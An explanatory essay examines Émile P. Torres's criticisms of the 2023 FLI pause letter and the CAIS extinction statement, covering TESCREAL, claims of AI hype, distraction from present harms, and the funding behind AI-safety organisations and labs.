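# Émile P. Torres on the 2023 AI pause letter and the CAIS statement on extinction risk

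## What did the two statements say, and who is Torres?

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and historian who studies how people have thought about human extinction. In 2023 they publicly criticised two short documents about the dangers of artificial intelligence. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By their own account, Torres had previously spent roughly ten years promoting the ideas from which many such warnings grew.

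### The pause letter

FLI dated its letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model the letter uses as its benchmark. On 29 March, as the press began covering the letter, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that it had more than 1,100 signatories. FLI's site now lists 31,810.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", immediately and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all the key actors (a lab that stopped alone would presumably fall behind). If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", such as an amount of computing, so the pause would have been hard to police.

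The labs were to spend the six months working with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. The protocols were supposed to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high bar for software that, according to the letter, not even its creators can understand or reliably control. Work on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust could continue. The Future of Life Institute repeated the point on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying it wanted neither a ban on all AI research nor the withdrawal of products already on the market.

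The letter also lists policies, which people tend to leave out when they argue about it later. FLI wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

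The signatories gave both near-term and long-term reasons for the pause. They asked whether machines should flood public debate with propaganda and whether people should automate away even the fulfilling jobs. They also asked about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and about losing control of civilisation. The first work in their footnotes is a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The next is *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how AI far beyond human ability could destroy humanity. Bender was not pleased with the citation, and Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* noted that none of the concerns in her paper centred on AI being too powerful.

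The FLI letter did not oppose AI as such. It ended by promising a flourishing future and a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had.

EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* began its list of early signatories with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang followed. The list also included two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Neither company was among those then building the most capable language models, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

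No pause followed. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

### The extinction statement

CAIS released its 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

This time the heads of the leading labs signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at the top of its list of notable signatories. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, executives from Microsoft and Google, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry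 Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

CAIS explained the statement's brevity in a preamble more than twice as long as the statement itself, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts, journalists and the public were already discussing many kinds of AI risk, but people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The succinct statement was meant to overcome that obstacle and create "common knowledge", meaning that experts who took extinction seriously would see how many others did, and would know that the others saw it too. The announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, said more bluntly that the aim was to move the subject further into the range of respectable opinion.

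A sentence written for that purpose has to leave out whatever the signatories disagree about, and CAIS left out how AI might kill people, how likely this is, how soon it might happen, and what anyone should do. The 22-word statement also omits the harms that people already feel, but CAIS called it "crucial" to address them in the accompanying press release, where its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

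Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, compared the two documents on the day the second appeared, and the difference between them matters for Torres's later arguments. Few heads of leading labs signed the FLI letter, which asked the labs to pause some of their work, while several signed the CAIS statement, which asked for no particular action. A chief executive could sign the CAIS statement and go on training new models without contradicting it, whereas signing the FLI letter committed the lab to a pause. This does not show that the executives were insincere, and Bengio and Russell, who run no such company, signed both.

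### How Torres came to the subject

Torres grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland and traces their interest in the end of the world to the talk of the Rapture they heard there. They kept that interest after losing their faith, earned degrees in philosophy and neuroscience, and then published two books on existential risk, in 2016 and 2017. The phrase commonly means a threat of human extinction, but in the literature Torres was contributing to, it covers anything that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

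They also wrote for FLI in those years. Torres says the institute later pushed them out and removed their writing from its site, after they had turned against its optimism about technology and argued for, among other things, a moratorium on AI development. If so, Torres's disagreement with the pause letter was never only about whether to pause.

Two ideas shaped the circle Torres belonged to. One was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview, Torres traced its moral basis to an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in the early 1970s. Most people would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries should give up such luxuries to save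 children dying far away. In the 2000s, Oxford philosophers including William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking which charities achieve the most for the money. By that measure, bed nets against malaria did well and disaster relief did badly. Torres still applauds part of this.

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism and extends Singer's reasoning about distance in space to distance in time. It is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. That mild claim is hard to object to, and Torres's concern begins with the estimated number of future people. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that if humanity colonised the local supercluster of galaxies, 10^38 people could live there, most of them as digital minds in computer simulations. A later estimate for the whole reachable universe was 10^58. Some 1.3 billion people live in severe poverty today. If an action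 now would help only one in a trillion trillion of those 10^58 future people, it would still help 10^34 people, so a simple head count would always favour them over people alive today.

Torres accepted this way of thinking for about a decade. They gave talks at longtermist organisations and published dozens of articles defending longtermism, and in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* they described their younger self as a "true believer". Their doubts began in 2018 with a book by Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar who was broadly sympathetic to longtermism. Häggström imagined the CIA telling the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. A president who takes Bostrom's sums literally would multiply 10^38 lives by one in a million to get 10^32, compare that with Germany's population of about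 80 million, and conclude that the US should destroy Germany.

A few days before Christmas 2019, Torres said on social media that wide acceptance of longtermism would be a catastrophe. They later wrote in Truthdig that they broke with longtermism because they thought it was bad philosophy and that people who took it literally could use it to "justify" extreme actions.

In the Current Affairs interview, Torres argued that people are clueless about what the world will look like in a million years, and should therefore work on problems they understand, such as poverty and climate change. This argument has less force against preventing extinction than against other long-range plans, since we don't need to forecast the far future to know that an extinct species won't be part of it. Torres's deeper argument is that a utilitarian who wants the largest possible total of well-being treats people as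 containers for it, and must count the non-birth of a happy person as a loss comparable to a death. On that view, the worst thing about a nuclear war that killed everyone would be that trillions of people never came to exist, and the eight billion deaths would matter far less. Torres finds this very implausible, and many philosophers agree with them. However, someone can care a great deal about the long-term future without holding this view.

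Torres cited longtermist writing when discussing extreme actions. Bostrom had written in 2002 that pre-emptive force should remain an option for protecting the future. Nick Beckstead, another founder of longtermism, had argued in a 2013 dissertation that saving lives in rich countries may matter more than saving them in poor ones, because rich countries do more to shape the future. Torres judges longtermists' conduct less harshly than their doctrine. Torres told Current Affairs that a number of longtermists do give money to relieve poverty, and conceded in Truthdig that their own fear of violence had been hypothetical in 2021. By 2023 Torres no longer considered it hypothetical, partly because of leaked notes from an AI safety workshop in which someone had proposed killing all AI researchers, though Torres allowed that it was unclear how serious the participants were.

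Torres's scholarly work in these years focused on *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of the idea. Torres argues in it that Christianity, by promising salvation, pushed the idea that humanity could simply cease to exist out of public discussion for centuries, and that the idea came back as religious belief declined. The book also distinguishes at least six senses of "extinction". In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) applied three of them to the CAIS statement. Terminal extinction means that Homo sapiens dies out for good. Final extinction means that the species dies out and leaves no successors of any kind. Normative extinction means that successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

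Torres calls the wider family of ideas TESCREAL. Torres and Gebru, who heads the research institute DAIR, introduced the acronym in 2023 and set out the full case in a paper in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It stands for transhumanism (using technology to move beyond human biology), extropianism (an especially optimistic early branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will bring an abrupt break in history), cosmism (the hope of spreading mind through the universe), rationalism (here an online community devoted to better reasoning, not the older school of philosophy), effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru treat the seven as one bundle because they have overlapping members and shared origins. According to DAIR's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their central claim is that the values driving much of the race to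 build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Torres uses "TESCREAList" for someone who accepts more than one of the seven. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objected that Torres too often writes as if anyone who accepts one accepts them all.

### Torres's comments, in order

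Torres addressed the two documents directly between March and June 2023. Their later pieces concern the movement behind the warnings, or the risk itself.

- **March 2023:** an interview with Popular Science about the pause letter.
- **30 May 2023:** posts on Twitter about the extinction statement, on the day of its release. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) reprinted them in edited form.
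- **11 June 2023:** the Salon essay on what "extinction" means in the CAIS statement.
- **15 June 2023:** Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, on the common origins of AI's boosters and its "doomers", an often resented label for people who think AGI will probably kill everyone unless someone stops it or makes it safe.
- **January 2024:** a comment in New Scientist on a survey of AI researchers about extinction, which Case Western Reserve University's *Émile Torres weighs in on superhuman AI panic* (2024) passed on.
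- **April 2024:** the First Monday paper with Gebru.
- **2025:** Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, an article in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics.
- **Around December 2025:** posts in Torres's own newsletter, among them a long one calling effective altruism a dangerous cult. Reletter's *Realtime Techpocalypse Newsletter* lists the titles.
- **6 May 2026:** an interview in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), on TESCREAL as a "secular religion".

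## Do such warnings feed AI hype and serve the companies?

Critics accused both documents of feeding AI hype, meaning claims that exaggerate what AI systems can do or will soon do. They made at least three complaints. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors said the pause letter overstated what existing systems could do. Torres said longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, attracted billionaires, and then become frightened of the result. Others said that talk of extinction advertises AI and helps companies shape the rules for it. The evidence for each complaint is quite different, though people often treat them as one.

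### Did the pause letter exaggerate?

"Stochastic Parrots", as the paper cited in the letter's first footnote is known, takes its name from its image of a language model as something that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Its four authors published a reply to the letter on 31 March 2023. According to Fox Business, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and they singled out the phrases "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". Bender, one of the four, agreed on Twitter that the labs were in an out-of-control race, but Popular Science quoted her as adding that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'" or was in the process of doing so.

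The Future of Life Institute had written that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. This overstated what AI could do in March 2023. The independent evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes on mostly software tasks, and a programmer who failed half of all four-minute jobs would not be competitive with other programmers.

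The sentence did much better as a forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours and finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. METR got the 27-hour figure on newer, harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with GPT-4's four minutes, but the horizon has clearly grown. Anyone who took the critics to mean that such systems would stay far below human ability was wrong within four years.

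But Bender's remark was about minds, and no set of software tasks can show whether a system has one. The case for a pause didn't depend on that either, since a system can be powerful and hard to control without having a mind. The reply's point about responsibility has aged best, because it holds however capable the systems become. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and the four authors complained that talk of digital minds shifts the blame from the builders to the systems.

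The charge of exaggeration fits the extinction statement less well, because its 22 words make no claim about existing systems. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, disputed its urgency instead. They argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. They suspected that most signatories expected runaway AI only after some scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee.

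### The saviour and the panic

In March 2023, Torres told Popular Science that longtermists "hyped-up AGI as this messianic thing", that billionaires believed them, and that companies then began building what they took to be the precursors of AGI. Now, Torres said, "suddenly they're freaking out that progress is moving too quickly".

Torres saw some of the promotion from the inside. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres recalled discussing with other longtermists how to get powerful people to take seriously the idea of superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Torres said it had been "a huge struggle" to convince researchers such as Hinton and Bengio that superintelligence would bring either utopia or annihilation.

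But "suddenly" is wrong, as Torres's own account shows. In the same conversation, they said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded the rationalist community and is now the best-known doomer, was already anxious about superintelligence in the early 2000s. That was years before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. The hope and the fear developed together, often in the same people, so Gebru's phrase "two sides of the same coin" describes the history better than a story of enthusiasm followed by panic.

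I think this makes Torres's complaint more interesting than the accusation of a late change of heart would be, because it can be true even if no one is lying. People who warn that a technology could end the world are also telling investors that it may be the most powerful technology ever made, and some investors will hear only the part about power.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk is the obvious example of someone who signed a letter asking others to stop and then competed with them. How bad this looks depends on how soon he did it, and the critics disagree about that. Gebru said twice in the Truthdig conversation that Musk announced his company, xAI, the day after the letter. Torres wrote in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that the gap was four months.

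Torres is roughly right about when Musk announced the company. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported the announcement on 12 July 2023, sixteen weeks after the date on the letter. But the company already existed when FLI published the letter. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* described a Nevada business filing that surfaced in April and showed that Musk had founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter's date. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* added that he was its sole director. So Gebru was wrong that it was the next day, and both she and Torres missed the March founding, which would have helped their case most.

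In 2026, during Musk's case against OpenAI, opposing counsel asked him in court why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running account of the trial, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. (The account says he signed before xAI was incorporated, but the filing shows he signed afterward.) *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) recounts that Musk started xAI because he thought a pause did not "seem realistic" and he might as well try to win the race.

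Someone could sincerely want a pause, expect not to get one, and build a company in the meantime. Keeping quiet about the company while asking rivals to stop is harder to excuse. Still, Musk is one signatory among thousands, and we can infer very little from his conduct about why Bengio or Russell signed.

One weakness of the proposal is that a new company with no model near GPT-4's level would have lost nothing from the pause and gained six months. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued more generally in March 2023 that, since people considered GPT-4 the most powerful model, a pause on anything stronger would mainly hold back OpenAI and let others catch up, including companies that employed some of the signatories.

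### What did a signature cost?

In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". People sometimes misattribute the phrase "self-serving hype" to Torres. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight they don't intend to have, although he also told the magazine that most of them meant well.

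The charge is weak against the pause letter. A pause would have taken months off OpenAI's lead, and OpenAI's chief executive did not sign. The letter probably gave GPT-4 some free publicity by treating it as the threshold of danger, but this was a side effect that OpenAI's rivals would have had little reason to want.

The extinction statement is a harder case because it called for no specific action. An executive who was afraid of AI and one acting out of self-interest would both have signed it, so the signature is poor evidence of either motive. We have to look at what the executives who signed said and did at other times.

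Some of that evidence suggests the warnings are sincere. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call extinction warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. He also allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Torres's own Salon essay quotes Altman in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, predicting that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

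Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* separates the modest charge that executives use fear to promote their products or put off regulation from the claim that Big Tech invented the whole narrative as a distraction. The conspiracy claim doesn't easily explain why the heads of most of the largest technology companies, such as Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which have at least as much AI to sell as the companies issuing warnings, have dismissed or played down the risk.

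The modest version still has defenders. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after its chief executive published a long essay on AI's existential risks, and argues that this was no coincidence. But the article also reports that the company was already looking for tens of billions more. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because a company that raises money this often will have a funding round soon after almost anything its chief executive writes.

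OpenAI has begun to treat warnings of doom as a problem for its business. Gizmodo reported in 2026 that Chris Lehane, a senior executive at the company, accused doomers of having a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and complained that nobody was properly selling the public on AI's benefits. This complaint would be odd if OpenAI were trying to sell its products by frightening people. But the company may have changed its mind about what sells, and what worked on investors in 2023 may not work on a public that has to live with the product.

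### What did the labs do when rules became binding?

The suspicion about regulation is better supported. Lazar and colleagues argued that the executives who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power", and warned against people who want both to profit from creating a danger and to be trusted to contain it. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That August, in an essay that Deccan Herald reprinted, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that the labs' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention" to imaginary scenarios and that the companies' promises to the White House were toothless.

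Altman was less welcoming when Europe proposed rules. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, quoted a complaint that weeks earlier he had talked about leaving the EU market over a proposal to make training data more transparent.

The clearest test came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and exposed them to legal action if their models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

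One popular theory is that big labs want heavy regulation because small competitors can't afford to comply. The labs' opposition to SB 1047 doesn't fit this theory well, since the bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have left most small companies alone. A simpler reading is that most of the labs liked the idea of regulation but disliked particular rules that would bind them soon. That is ordinary corporate behaviour and doesn't show that their fear of extinction was fake, but it does give legislators a reason not to let them write the rules.

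The people inside these companies do not all want the same thing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the four companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. This request commits them to more than the extinction statement did, but to much less than an immediate pause.

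The executives' warnings may also create legal risk for their companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If a court takes the argument seriously, the warnings will have hurt the companies, even if they also served as advertising. But few signatories probably expected this in 2023, so the lawsuit is weak evidence about their motives then.

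### Do the warnings distract from present harm?

Even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other problems, and this was the complaint Torres pressed hardest in 2023. They told Popular Science that the pause letter "says nothing about social justice" and does not acknowledge the harm that companies like OpenAI had already caused. Their example was the Kenyan contractors who read graphic material to make ChatGPT safer for its users, reportedly for poverty-level wages. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru cited a Wall Street Journal report in which one of these workers said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family.

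Torres's allies made similar complaints. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Torres's description of FLI's letter is nearly accurate, but it could mislead someone who hadn't read it. The letter's passages on propaganda, jobs, liability and economic disruption express social concerns that don't depend on extinction, and its footnotes cite a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models. But its main text doesn't discuss racial and sexual bias, how much data labelers are paid, or whose work the companies used to train their models. It also places almost all the harm in the future and doesn't describe any that a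 company has already done.

When CAIS published its statement in May, Torres questioned the signatories' motives. "You'll never see these people signing a document like this" about the harms AI companies were already causing, Torres wrote in posts that Salon quoted the next day. Torres added that the signatories saw such harms as "mere ripples", a phrase Bostrom had used for the worst disasters of the past. In other posts that day, which HOLO excerpted, Torres argued that elites care about extinction because it would affect them too, whereas lesser harms to marginalised people don't attract such a list of signatories. Torres said those people would lose either way, because AGI might kill them along with everyone else, or the effort to prevent that might use up resources that could have helped them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, objected on much the same grounds in *Meredith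 Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that waiting for a threat that includes the most privileged implies that threats to everyone else don't yet matter.

The argument has some merit. It would explain why chief executives and their critics could both sign a sentence about extinction when they might not both sign one about data workers' wages. But it is a claim about motives, and most of the signatories never called anything a "mere ripple". "Never" was also too strong if Torres meant to include the pause letter's organisers. In October 2023 FLI joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter asking for US policies against both present harms and emerging threats, though that doesn't show that Altman or Hassabis would have signed such a letter.

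Dan Hendrycks of CAIS replied to such criticism that societies can manage several risks at once. He said it would be reckless to care only about present harms, and that it would "also be reckless to ignore them". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, supports looking beyond present harms. It argues that a big enough possible disaster deserves serious discussion even when its probability is low. Hendrycks is right as a matter of logic, and few of his critics would deny it, but they doubt that attention can be spread across several risks this way in practice.

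In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of that doubt. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how much the groups worried about different dangers.

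Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which holds that reading about AI catastrophe makes people forget about problems such as bias.

It is weaker evidence against Torres, because a survey participant can give a high score to every danger on the list. A legislative committee has a fixed number of hearings, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing AI takeover can't spend the same million on data workers. Blake Richards, an AI researcher in Montreal, argued in 2023 that politicians who are given a long list of AI risks will remember extinction, not the biased model that assesses mortgages. The experiments also tested headlines, not years of press coverage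 and lobbying.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that such warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Torres's May posts were about resources, so settling the matter would require evidence from grant records and committee schedules, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't set out to study.

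## Do the funding ties count against the warnings?

Grant records can at least show who paid for the warnings. In their June 2023 essay on the extinction statement, Torres wrote that "at least 90%" of CAIS's funding "comes from the TESCREAL community itself". They acknowledged that not everyone who signed was a TESCREAList, though they thought many of the notable signatories were. The essay doesn't break down the 90% figure.

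### The Center for AI Safety's money

CAIS was fourteen months old when Torres wrote, and nearly all its money had come from two donors. One was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who turned out to be committing an enormous fraud. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the bankrupt exchange was trying to trace its old payments and had said in a court motion that it gave CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022.

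The other was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* gives the amount of its first large grant to the center. *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, both from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, give the amounts of the next two.

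| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX | at least $6,500,000 |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 |
| **Total before June 2023** | | **at least $17,118,729** |

These numbers fit CAIS's tax filings. Intellispect's copy of the filing for 2022 lists $6,658,500 in contributions and no grants still owed to CAIS at the end of the year. Subtracting FTX's money leaves at most $158,500 from everyone else, so the November grant must have reached the accounts later. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* confirms this, listing $9,185,729 from Good Ventures in 2023, exactly the sum of the November and April grants.

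For the share to fall below 90%, other donors would have had to give CAIS more than $1.9 million by June 2023. There are two candidates. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, but that is an effective altruist group too, so its money would push Torres's percentage up. Grantable also records $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation over 2023 and 2024. That foundation passes on gifts from private donors, and the filings don't name them. Most of the money would have had to arrive in the first five months of 2023, from people with no connection to the bundle, to make Torres wrong. Their figure is very probably right, and may be too low. (Torres couldn't have seen the tax filing or the FTX motion, which both date from that autumn.)

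However, these records measure effective altruist money, and a TESCREAList has to accept at least two of the seven ideologies. A grant record doesn't show what the donor thinks about colonising space. Open Philanthropy also funds farm animal welfare, global health and scientific research. A person can give money to CAIS just because they are afraid that AI will kill their children. If we treat FTX as a business and count only Open Philanthropy, the known share drops to about 62%. We can't calculate a percentage if we require evidence that each donor accepts at least two of the ideologies.

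CAIS's dependence on Open Philanthropy began to wind down soon after Torres wrote about it. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes a last payment of $1,866,559, meant to cover about a year of operations. CAIS also received $333,333 from OpenAI in 2024, according to Grantable. That is less than 3% of the grant money Grantable lists for CAIS in 2023 and 2024, and it came too late to influence the extinction statement.

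### The Future of Life Institute's money

The 90% figure applies only to CAIS. FLI's money comes overwhelmingly from one person, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls him "our largest donor by far". It also credits Elon Musk with seed funding for an early programme of research grants, and says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has sat on FLI's board since the beginning, has donated in the past. It doesn't give the amount of any of these gifts.

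InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, values Buterin's 2021 gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, these amounts are less than half of one per cent of Buterin's gift.

The Future of Life Institute has been relying on his gift. A financial statement shows that it raised only $21,898 from donors in 2022, when it passed on $372.7 million to other charities. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, it raised $4.9 million and spent at least $16.3 million.

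So whether "TESCREAL money" paid for the pause letter depends on how we classify Buterin. In the same weeks of 2021, he gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and to GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists. But he also gave about a billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency to COVID relief in India. Torres could reasonably count his money as TESCREAL money, and someone else could reasonably disagree. Depending on that choice, the TESCREAL share of FLI's funding is either nearly all of it or very little.

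The Future of Life Institute says that Buterin has no part in its decisions and that it takes no money from companies trying to build AGI. Tallinn is a more awkward case because an earlier version of the institute's finance page said that donors don't influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current version describes him as one of five directors, bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

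### Torres's case against the doomers

Tallinn is also the first example in Torres's June 2024 essay for Salon, which turns from who funded the warnings to how some of the doomers had themselves funded the labs. Tallinn had called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century and was among the first to sign the pause letter. Yet he invested in DeepMind in 2011 and, by Torres's account, put $25 million into Anthropic in 2021 and led its first big funding round, worth $124 million. Torres writes that he "donated" the $25 million, which is an odd word because Anthropic was raising investment. Fortune (2020) strengthens the case by describing Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI as well, so he had helped to finance three of the competing labs.

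In 2006 Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, when they were about to start DeepMind and needed money. Torres writes that Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion after the event, asked him for backing and got $1.85 million. A year later Legg wrote on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman has since said that Yudkowsky "helped DeepMind get funding" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though Torres acknowledges that Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky.

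Torres concludes that without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race now. Torres thinks the doomers expected someone to build AGI eventually and considered themselves the safest people to do it. Torres says that some doomers now want governments to turn to them for the solution, and that Tallinn has joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Torres compares this to drilling a hole in a boat and then asking to be made captain. Torres writes that "it's time to let someone else have the mic" and that politicians should stop listening to these people.

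The history supports a weaker conclusion than the one Torres draws. Altman's point was that hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously at the time, so the early money mattered more than its size suggests. Torres plausibly says that DeepMind might not have started when it did, but it is much harder to believe that there would be no race at all. By Torres's own figures, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $4 billion into Anthropic. Companies like these would surely have become interested in language models once the models were useful, regardless of who attended a conference in 2010.

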